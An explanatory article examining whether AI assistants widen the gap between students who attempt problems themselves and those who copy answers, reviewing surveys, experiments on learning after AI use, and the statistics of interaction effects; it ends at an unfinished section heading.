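# Do AI assistants widen the gap between people who learn actively and people who accept answers?

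## What the question means and how a gap is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. Students use them to explain ideas, summarise readings and draft essays, and many people use them at work. Researchers disagree about how this affects people's own skills, including how the effects differ from person to person. The same assistant may leave some people better at a task and others worse, perhaps because of how they use it.

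Two students, Ruth and Daniel, give the same exercise to the same assistant. A disease affects one person in a hundred, and a test for it detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? Ruth tries the problem first and gets 90%. The assistant's answer is about 15%, so she asks why they differ and realizes she forgot the false alarms among the many healthy people. Daniel pastes the question in and copies out 15%. Both hand in the right answer, so a teacher who sees only the homework cannot tell them apart.

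Ruth's behaviour is active use, which means attempting the task before asking, or questioning or correcting the assistant's answer. Daniel's is passive acceptance, which means adopting the answer with little or no reasoning of one's own. Some researchers call the extreme case cognitive surrender. Both terms describe what a person does on a particular occasion, so the same person can do either. Daniel may argue with the assistant for an hour about a song he is writing, and Ruth may copy an answer just before a deadline.

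Cognitive offloading is one of several related ideas that psychologists had named before chatbots existed. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) uses the term for physical actions that reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. For assistants, it means using an external tool to reduce those demands. This is broader than passive acceptance, because Ruth also offloaded some of the work after making her own attempt.

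Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka (1996) studied people working with automated decision aids and described automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem that the system failed to flag, and errors of commission, when they act on bad advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The review predates today's assistants, but it is a reason not to assume that skilled people are immune. Overreliance is the narrower term for following an assistant's output when it is wrong.

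People also differ in how much they like to think. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1982) called this need for cognition, "the tendency for an individual to engage in and enjoy thinking" (quoted in Improve with Metacognition's *The Need for Cognition Scale*). They measured it with a questionnaire of 34 items, such as "I prefer complex to simple problems", which people rate from 1 to 5 according to how well each describes them (UBC Sauder, *Need for Cognition (NFC)*). A shorter version followed in 1984. According to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, people with low scores can match the thinking of high scorers when a situation strongly calls for it, and high scorers may make little effort when it does not.

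### How many students use assistants

The largest recent survey is part of PISA, a test of 15-year-olds that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took in 2025. It is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In OECD countries, 46% of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reported from the same results that 86% had used one for at least one of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire. About one student in five uses AI for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

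*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, in which 95% used AI in some way and 94% used it for assessed work. The most common use in assessed work was having concepts explained, at 61%. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3% in 2024. These categories do not separate active from passive users, because a student may accept an explanation without question or check every line of a pasted paragraph.

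Figures for school pupils vary with the question and the country. A RAND survey found that the share of American students, from middle school to college, who use AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025 (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*, 2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. In Germany, a survey of 1,200 people aged 12 to 19, conducted from May to July 2026, found that 92% had used AI at least occasionally, and that three-quarters of those users had used it for homework or learning (EconoTimes, *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications*, 2026).

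### Three gaps that can move in different directions

The question covers at least three gaps. The first is in assisted performance, meaning how well people do with the assistant available. The second is in unassisted performance, meaning how well the same people do once they no longer have it, which is the usual measure of learning. The third is in the ability to catch the assistant's errors.

Suppose a class has one group with strong prior skills and another with weak ones. Students in the strong group mostly attempt problems before asking the assistant, while those in the weak group mostly copy its answers. All the scores below are invented. For simplicity, students who practise without an assistant neither improve nor decline.

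| Average score out of 100 (invented) | Stronger group | Weaker group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| With AI available | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| After practising with AI, on a test without it | 72 | 46 | 26 |

A school that looked only at homework would see the gap shrink from 20 points to 6 and might conclude that the assistant had made students much more equal. An exam taken without the assistant would show a gap of 26 points, and both measurements would be accurate.

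Scores with AI also partly reflect how well students catch the assistant's errors. If a test has 100 questions and the assistant alone gets 84 right, students who copy everything score 84. Students who score 90 have corrected a net six of its 16 mistakes. With a better assistant that gets 98 right, catching errors can add at most two points, even if nobody has become better or worse at spotting them. A small gap in assisted performance is therefore weak evidence that people are equally able to supervise the assistant. To measure that ability directly, researchers have to look at cases where the assistant is wrong, often by planting errors, and count how many each person notices. Outside the classroom, this ability is part of oversight capacity, which is the ability of people, individually and as a workforce, to notice and correct an AI system's errors.

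### The interaction effect

Researchers can test whether a gap widens by fitting an equation, called a regression, to everyone's scores:

Score = a + b1·Background + b2·AI + b3·(Background × AI)

In the invented class, Background is 1 for stronger students and 0 for weaker ones, and AI is 1 for students who had the assistant and 0 for those who did not. The average score of weaker students without AI is a, which is 50, and the gap between the groups without AI is b1, which is 20. The assistant's effect on weaker students is b2, which readers often mistake for its average effect on all students. The interaction effect, b3, is the assistant's effect on stronger students minus its effect on weaker ones.

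On the test without the assistant, practising with it lowered the weaker group's scores by 4 points and raised the stronger group's by 2. So b2 is −4 and b3 is 2 − (−4) = 6, which matches the gap's growth from 20 to 26 points. On the test with AI available, the weaker group gained 34 points and the stronger group 20, so b3 is −14 and the gap shrinks. A positive b3 means that the gap widens, as long as higher values of Background mark the people who start ahead. Background can also be a pretest score or a need-for-cognition score, in which case b3 is the change in the assistant's effect for each extra point.

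A positive b3 can mean that everyone gains and the strong students gain more, or that the weak students get worse, and a teacher would respond to these very differently. The value of b3 also depends on the test. Students who start at 70 out of 100 can gain at most 30 points, so an easy test can make a gap seem to close because the strongest students are already near the maximum score.

The greater difficulty is sample size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) sets out the arithmetic for an experiment with N people, half of whom receive a treatment, and two equally large groups of people. An average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of that effect (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 2σ/√N. An interaction is the difference between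 two differences, calculated from four means of N/4 people each, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which Gelman considers a reasonable starting assumption, it takes sixteen times as many.

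If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a difference of 6 points is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations (SD), the unit researchers use to compare studies that used different tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs enough students that the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. In this example, that takes roughly 200 students for an average effect of 6 points, nearly 800 for a 6-point widening of the gap, and more than 3,000 for a 3-point widening.

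The multiple of sixteen is a default and has exceptions. In the invented class, the average effect on unassisted scores is a loss of 1 point, because the gains and losses nearly cancel, and detecting it would take about 7,000 students. The interaction is six times larger, so a study that reported only the average would miss the larger effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a methods article by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues, calls such cases reversed interactions and separates them from cases where an effect only weakens or disappears in one group. It also notes that interactions are often modest in size.

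Small studies can miss an interaction or exaggerate it. In Gelman's standard case, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. When such a study does find one, the estimate is on average more than three times too big. If background is measured unreliably, such as with a short questionnaire, the study needs even more participants. A clear effect among strong students and no clear effect among weak ones is not enough to show that the effects differ, since the difference between them may be well within the range of chance.

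Educational psychologists have studied a similar question. In *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed decades of research on aptitude–treatment interaction, the idea that the same teaching suits some learners better than others. They found that many interactions had been reported but few held up well across studies, in part because the samples were too small.

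### Random access and chosen habits

Suppose a school randomly chooses which students get an AI assistant. Before they get it, the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as motivation. Any later difference in their scores, beyond what chance would produce, is an effect of access to the assistant. This is also true among stronger students and among weaker ones, so the experiment can show whether access affects them differently. It cannot show that prior skill causes that difference, because stronger students may also have quieter homes or more confidence, which the school did not assign at random.

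Surveys lack this protection, since students may turn to chatbots because they are already struggling. In the PISA results, students who never or almost never used AI to draft texts for writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, against 481 for those who did so daily or almost daily, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Across specific schoolwork tasks, the OECD puts the lead of non-users at around 20 points, which it equates to about a year of schooling. But the OECD cautions in its report, which Hong quotes, that lower scores among users don't necessarily mean that AI did the harm, since they could also come from differences in which students use it and how.

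The scores give that warning some support. Among students who use AI for general help with learning, weekly users do about as well as non-users once scores are adjusted for socio-economic status, while Hong reports lower scores among both daily and rare users. If AI did more damage the more students used it, rare users should outscore weekly ones.

Comparing active with passive users inside the AI group of a randomised experiment has the same problem, because students were assigned the assistant at random but chose how to use it. If those who questioned its answers later do better on the exam, the questioning may have helped them, or they may have known more to begin with, since it takes some knowledge of a subject to see that an answer looks wrong. Researchers can adjust for a pretest, but only for the differences it measured. They also can't identify comparable students in the control group,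 because nobody can observe how those students would have used the assistant.

The PISA data contain a likely example. The OECD found that students who use AI frequently and have learned at school to assess the quality of AI-generated information score slightly higher in science than those who use it rarely or never. Socio-economically advantaged students report such lessons more often, so advantage, rather than the habit of checking, could account for some of the difference.

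Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising how students use the assistant as well as whether they have access to it. They might give half the students an interface with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they accept a recommendation, such as by entering their own answer first. Or they might assign some students a tutor that offers scaffolding, which means guiding learners through steps they complete themselves and withdrawing that help as they improve. A difference between the groups is then an effect of the design, though students who must enter their own answer first can still type a random guess to see the assistant's.

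## How handing work to an assistant affects what people learn

People who practise with an assistant usually produce better work while they have it. Several studies have found that once it is taken away, they do worse than people who practised without one, though at least one experiment found that they do better. The effect seems to depend largely on which part of the work they hand over and what they would have learned by doing it themselves.

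### Why an early answer can reduce learning

One way to solve the disease problem that Ruth and Daniel handed in is to imagine 1,000 people. Ten have the disease and nine of those test positive, while about 50 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So nine of the roughly 59 positive results, or about 15%, are correct. Ruth did not reach this answer on her own, but to try she had to recall what a detection rate means and decide which numbers mattered, while Daniel copied the answer without doing either.

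The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow people down while they study but help them remember later. Examples include recalling a fact without looking it up and producing an answer instead of recognising one. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, argues that a chatbot can remove these difficulties, so that students finish sooner and remember less.

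Ruth's mistake was useful too. Because she had committed to 90%, she could see from the assistant's 15% that her method left something out, and she went looking for it. Daniel had no answer of his own to compare, so he could read all of the same explanation without finding out which step he would have got wrong.

A person who hands work to an assistant may also overestimate what he has learned, since a clear explanation is easier to follow than to reproduce. Barcaui calls this "borrowed competence" and offers it as a hypothesis, but did not measure it. In one experiment, students underestimated their scores instead. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, and tested them without it a week later. Both groups guessed that they had scored about 37% on that test,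 but the average was 51%. Students who had been free to use AI thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 percentage points, close to the researchers' estimate of 3.9. However, they made these guesses just after an unaided test, and false confidence may be stronger during study, while the explanation is still on the screen.

Handing over one problem may also affect how hard people try on the next. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest two reasons in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Someone who has watched a chatbot finish tasks in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels slower and harder. And someone who has not struggled through problems has little basis for judging what they can manage. The first effect would reinforce itself, because each task handed over makes the next one seem more tiresome. The researchers did not test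 either explanation directly.

In a simple economic model by Contractor and Reyes, a student with an essay to write divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. If an assistant explains things, the student learns more from each unit of effort spent on research. But if it also writes the essay, the student has less reason to make an effort, because their own work no longer improves what they hand in. They then do less research and less writing, and so get less out of the explanations too. Whether they end up knowing more depends on which effect is larger.

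In the model, students hand over the essay when the assistant's version is good enough compared with their own, and those who care more about knowing the subject are less willing to do so. Among students who care equally, weaker writers would therefore hand over the essay more readily. All students would hand over essays more often if the assistant were better.

### Three experiments on practice and giving up

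Liu and colleagues tested how people handle problems just after losing access to an AI assistant. For their first experiment, they recruited 354 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and gave them twelve fraction problems, ranging from one-step calculations such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step ones. About half the participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. The session took about 13 minutes.

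The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The results below are for the three final problems, which both groups did without help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
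| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone in the AI group who could not do fractions could reach three by copying answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group lost far more of its weakest members. If everyone left out would have solved a fifth of the final problems, including them would give averages of about 60% for the control group and 56% for the AI group, eliminating most of the gap.

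Liu and colleagues recognised the flaw and fixed it in the second experiment. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The control group also got a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the final problems. The gap fell to 6 points, or 0.20 SD, which chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.019). It was about the same, 85% against 78%, among people who had solved all three easy problems.

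The evidence on giving up is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference was clearer in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so the measures of skipping and solving overlap. Dividing the share solved by the share attempted in the second experiment gives roughly 79% for the AI group and 83% for the control group, which suggests that people in the AI group tried fewer problems and got a larger share of those wrong.

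It is less clear that the assistant damaged anyone's ability. Before the final problems, people in the control group had worked through eleven others by hand and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. One of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem whose answer many people in the AI group had only copied. No group rested instead of doing the practice problems, so the experiment cannot show whether the assistant harmed people's ability or they only missed practice. The difference may not matter for a student, since homework is meant to be practice.

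At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and the 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

People who asked for answers scored 11 points lower than those who asked for hints, but this gap may partly reflect differences between the people, who chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored the assistant practised in much the same way as those who never had one, yet scored 12 points higher, a difference more than twice its standard error. The most likely reason is that people who turn down answers are better at fractions or more determined. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the three easy problems at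 the start, but a test that short and easy would miss many differences in skill. They also say that their comparison is not necessarily causal.

All three experiments measured performance within minutes, among adults who had little reason to care how well they did. They show that people can perform worse after a short period of copying than after a short period of practice, but they do not show whether the difference lasts until the next day.

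### Ten years of records from a mathematics website

Long-term effects are harder to study by experiment, since few schools could keep a random half of their students away from chatbots for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) instead studied records from ALEKS, a website that more than four million students a year use to learn mathematics. The records didn't show who used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and answer within seconds, with graph problems, which are much harder to hand over because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

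If students worked faster after 2022 because the website or the teaching had improved, they should have sped up on both kinds. If they were pasting problems into chatbots, they should have sped up mainly on word problems. The researchers estimated the difference with a regression on 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025:

Average log time = topic + quarter + b × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT's release)

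The topic term accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affected all problems at once. Because time is in logarithms, b is close to a percentage change. For college students b was −0.0284, meaning that time on word problems fell by about 2.8% each quarter relative to graph problems, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% for high-school students and 9.0% for middle-school students. The researchers detected no change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots. Times on graph problems were stable.

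A second set of records indicates that AI is the likely cause. More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to decide which mathematics course new students should take. Some supervise the test, while others let students take it at home. Relative to time spent on graph problems, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised tests but did not fall in supervised ones.

Rismanchian and colleagues measured the change in students' knowledge using questions that the system adds to these tests at random, about one question in thirty. Most other questions depend on a student's earlier answers, which would have distorted the comparison. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the share of correct answers fell by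 less than 25%. For example, a group that used to get 60% right had odds of 1.5, and cutting those by a quarter gives 1.125, or about 53% right. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in odds could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 44%.

In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%. The researchers argue that nothing except AI use would be likely to lower scores in one setting and raise them in the other. Their argument is persuasive for the rise, which looks like students using chatbots during the test, but the fall could have a separate cause. If new students had become worse at reading long questions, for example because the pandemic disrupted their schooling, supervised scores on word problems would have dropped even if nobody had used AI to study. Scores on the two kinds of problem moved in parallel before ChatGPT, which counts against such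 a slow decline, but these records begin only in the third quarter of 2020.

The study times and the test scores also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether a student who copied homework later failed a test question. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Chatbots can now read images and operate a web browser, so graph problems are no longer as hard for them as they once were. If students had already begun using chatbots for those problems too, the comparison would understate the change.

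### Tests taken weeks later

Barcaui's experiment tested memory directly, after a longer delay than most. In late 2024, 120 business students at a Brazilian university had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. A random half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the others used course notes, library databases and ordinary web searches. About 45 days later, they took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

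Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The two groups lost almost equal numbers, but the students who missed the test may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly be as small as 0.24 SD or as large as 1.12 SD. The test also covered the whole set of topics, although each student had prepared a talk on only one. Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but the ChatGPT group may have learned less in the first place. The students took no test just after studying, and the article's forgetting curves start both groups at 100%.

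Students with ChatGPT reported studying less, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in test scores shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5 and remained statistically significant. This suggests that reduced study time explains part of the gap, but the adjustment is unreliable because students estimated their own hours and having ChatGPT partly affected how long they studied. The published figures for study time are also inconsistent. The averages and standard deviations imply a test statistic of about 11, but the article gives 4.92.

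*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (2026), by Jiani Li, Yidong Liu and Yong Ye, reports a larger randomised trial of 583 students in twelve analytics courses. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher on practice problems than students who had only a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without any tools. Since the comparison group could look things up online, outside help alone cannot explain the loss. Students using a search engine usually have to find the relevant page and apply it to their problem themselves, whereas ChatGPT can do both for them.

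A working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu found the same reversal in 30 months of records from 26,811 pupils at Chinese secondary schools, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. With AI, homework scores rose by 18% and homework took about a third less time, but closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The study was not randomised, so its exam figure is weaker evidence of cause than the trial's, but it covers ordinary schooling over a much longer period.

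### Why a pooled average is weak evidence here

In April 2026, a journal retracted a widely read meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effect on learning. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, who published it in 2025, had combined the results of 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved students' learning performance by an average of 0.87 SD, a very large effect for any educational method. That figure should no longer count as evidence of a benefit, though the retraction isn't evidence of harm.

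Better statistical methods would not settle which scores a meta-analysis should count. In Li, Liu and Ye's trial, ChatGPT raised practice scores by 7.14 points and lowered exam scores by 4.18, so whether the trial counts for or against ChatGPT depends on which score a reviewer enters under "performance". Averaging the two gives a gain of about 1.5 points, which measures neither the work students handed in nor what they knew. Studies that measure only the work students produce with the assistant will push any pooled average upward.

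The studies also test different treatments. Contractor and Reyes point out that many use a chatbot restricted or customised for teaching, which reveals little about the ordinary chatbots most students use. Some studies compare AI with another active method, such as taking notes, and others with whatever students would normally do. In many, students decide how long to work, so the result depends on both how much they learn per hour and how many hours they work.

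An average can also hide a widening gap because, as in the invented class, gains among strong students and losses among weak ones can nearly cancel out. Adding more studies would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal the gap.

### What separates harm from benefit

The best evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same assistant and randomly steer some people away from taking answers. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, including a Turkish school trial by Bastani and colleagues with a tutor that withheld answers, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. The other two found no such benefit. One compared a guided tutor with ordinary ChatGPT and found similar gains in knowledge. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not improve. So reducing copying often helps, but it doesn't always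 get students to think for themselves. These experiments also compare only ways of using AI, so the better way could still be worse than working without it.

The time students spend working also matters. Contractor and Reyes gave all their students up to 35 minutes to read about a topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an immediate test and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Both groups worked for about the same time, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Barcaui ran a similar experiment, in which undergraduates used ordinary ChatGPT to learn about an unfamiliar technical subject, and found the opposite. One difference is that Barcaui's students prepared over two weeks instead of in a single short session, and those with ChatGPT reported working far fewer hours than the others. Contractor and Reyes also report that in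 the Chinese schools, the loss in exam scores was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other pupils scored just as well. Slower pupils may simply be more conscientious, so this suggests but doesn't prove that the extra time made the difference.

The effect probably also depends on what people are trying to learn. Someone practising fractions learns by doing the calculation, so an assistant that does it removes nearly all of the exercise. Someone reading about gene editing for a test of facts and concepts can hand over some of the writing and still learn from the reading. The same student might do worse on a test of essay writing. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, however, students who had access to AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it a week later. The difference was 0.24 SD, just short of conventional statistical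 significance.

Incentives may be another reason for the conflicting results, though no experiment described here has isolated their effect. Contractor and Reyes paid students partly according to how well they did, so copying without learning could cost them money. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers. Homework that earns credit whether or not the student understands it is closer to the arrangement in Liu and colleagues' study, at least until an exam tests that understanding.

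## What active and passive users do differently

The average result for everyone who has an assistant combines people like Ruth, who tried the disease problem before asking, with people like Daniel, who copied the answer. To separate the two groups, researchers need a record of what each person did and when. Several teams have collected chat logs or screen recordings while people learned something new, then tested those people without the assistant.

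### Five ways of using the same assistant

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 318 university students for a short online course in a subject new to them, either game theory or the programming language Python. Within each course, the researchers randomly gave two-thirds of the students a chat panel running GPT-4o and gave the rest no AI. Students had 40 minutes for readings and videos, then 20 minutes each for an assignment, a review and an exam. During the exam, all students could look at the course materials but none could use GPT.

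Annotators read each student's chats from the assignment and recorded whether the student had tried the problem first, what they asked for and what they did with the reply. The researchers then gave each student one of five labels.

| Behaviour | What the student did | Game theory students | Python students | Exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Ignored the assistant | 33 | 5 | About the same |
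| Rote adoption | Took answers without trying first | 47 | 28 | Little or no better |
| Active trial | Tried problems before asking | 47 | 16 | Higher |
| Verification | Checked replies or asked follow-up questions about them | 7 | 5 | Higher |
| Error correction | Replaced the assistant's wrong answer with a right one | 24 | 0 | Higher |

Daniel's behaviour would count as rote adoption. Ruth's would count as verification, which took priority over active trial when a student did both. Active trial, verification and error correction correspond to active use. Yi and colleagues group abstention with rote adoption as "limited engagement", but a student who ignores the assistant does all the work alone instead of accepting its answers.

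Students who used GPT, including rote adopters, generally outscored the control group on the assignment. The scores of rote adopters and active users differed only on the exam.

The labels have some weaknesses. Only twelve students in the two courses counted as verifiers. Students counted as error correctors only if they reached the right answer after the assistant had given a wrong one, so the label partly selects people who already understood the material and excludes those who suspected a mistake but could not fix it. Nobody in the Python course received this label, because GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on those problems.

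A student may also work through an easy problem at the start of an assignment and copy the answer to a hard one fifteen minutes later, so a single label can hide how much students change. About a third of students turned to the assistant for an answer before making a real attempt at the first game theory problem, and more than 80% did so on the last. The Python students showed the same pattern, and many students in both courses said they had too little time.

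### How much of the background gap goes with behaviour

Yi and colleagues grouped students into three levels of prior knowledge, based on a short quiz at the start, and three levels of university rank. In game theory, the share of active users rose by 17 percentage points with each step up in university rank and by 16 points with each step up in prior knowledge. Python students with more prior knowledge also used GPT actively more often. Active use in Python also rose by 16 points with each step up in university rank, but with only 54 students this could be due to chance (p = 0.127).

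Students from higher-ranked universities also scored higher on the exam. To see how much of that lead went with active use, the researchers fitted two equations to the scores of students who had GPT:

Score = a + b·University

Score = a′ + b′·University + c·Active

University is 1, 2 or 3, and Active is 1 for active users and 0 for everyone else. In Python, students scored 2.235 points higher for each step up in university rank (b = 2.235). This lead fell to 1.552 points once the equation included behaviour. Behaviour therefore accounts for 0.683 points of the lead, a share that Yi and colleagues put at 30.5%.

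The size of the drop depends on how much more common active use was at better universities and how much better active users scored. The share of active users rose by 0.161 with each step up in university rank. A drop of 0.683 therefore implies that active users outscored other students from universities of the same rank by about 4.2 points (0.683 ÷ 0.161). In game theory, active users led by only about 1.4 points, and the university coefficient fell from 1.765 to 1.524, so behaviour accounted for 13.7% of the original coefficient.

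The Python figure for university rank is the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 points runs from −0.125 to 1.714, so the true amount could be zero. The intervals for prior knowledge in both courses, and for university rank in game theory, lie just above zero. Even where the figures are more reliable, "accounts for" describes a pattern in the scores and doesn't mean that teaching students to use GPT actively would remove that share of the gap.

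### Whether access to GPT widened the gap

The control group allows a more direct test because it shows how far ahead students with stronger backgrounds were without GPT. In the table below, their lead without GPT is their lead with GPT minus the interaction effect.

| Course and background measure | Lead per step up, with GPT | Lead per step up, without GPT | Interaction effect | Part of the lead with GPT that goes with behaviour |
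|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, university rank | 2.24 | 1.11 | +1.13 | 0.68 |
| Python, prior knowledge | 2.75 | 1.70 | +1.05 | 0.87 |
| Game theory, university rank | 1.77 | 1.64 | +0.13 | 0.24 |
| Game theory, prior knowledge | 1.21 | 1.18 | +0.03 | 0.23 |

All four interaction effects are positive, which would mean a widening gap, but none is statistically significant. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the two estimates for each course come from the same students, and students at higher-ranked universities probably also tend to know more. Even if GPT had no effect on the gap, the estimates for two separate courses would both be positive about one time in four.

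The samples were also too small to detect anything but a very large change. If the researchers had split each course into equal halves by background, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a widening only if it reached about 0.8 SD in game theory or 1.3 SD in Python, where the control group had 27 students. The results are therefore compatible with no widening in either course, and in Python also with a large one.

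In game theory, students from better universities led by about 1.64 points per step in the control group and 1.77 in the GPT group, so nearly all of the lead existed without GPT. Behaviour accounts for 0.24 points of the lead in the GPT group, which is more than the 0.13-point increase. This suggests that some of the advantage associated with active use would have existed anyway, though the estimates are too rough to settle much. The Python figures better fit the idea that behaviour widens the gap, since the university lead roughly doubles with GPT.

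In game theory, the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge narrowed on one measure, the assignment, when GPT was available. Each step up in prior knowledge was associated with a lead that was 1.39 points smaller in the GPT group than in the control group (p = 0.032). The other three interaction estimates for assignment scores were not significant. GPT may have brought students' assignment scores closer together without doing the same for their exam scores.

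### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone was paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible.

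They then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The group without AI had a higher average score at every level of coding experience, though only four participants had less than four years.

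Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 developers in the AI group into six patterns.

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
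| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the assistant repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of developers who had no AI, while the twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. Active users therefore seem to have avoided the loss, without clearly learning more than they would have on their own. The order of the patterns is unreliable because the groups are so small; the 86%, for example, comes from two people.

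The developers in the bottom row asked the assistant many questions, sometimes as many as fifteen. But these were requests such as "Does that look right?", which left the checking to the assistant, so the number of questions a person asks is a poor measure of active use. Developers who typed out the assistant's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as those who pasted it, which suggests that the extra time helped only if people spent it thinking about the code.

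The gap between the AI group and the control group was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. People would need the same skill to catch mistakes in code that an assistant wrote. One likely reason for the gap is that the control group had more practice. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. More of the control group's errors also came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it. To fix such an error, a developer has to learn how the library works. Shen and Tamkin did not plan the breakdown by question type, so the finding needs to be replicated.

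### Replacing one's own work or adding to it

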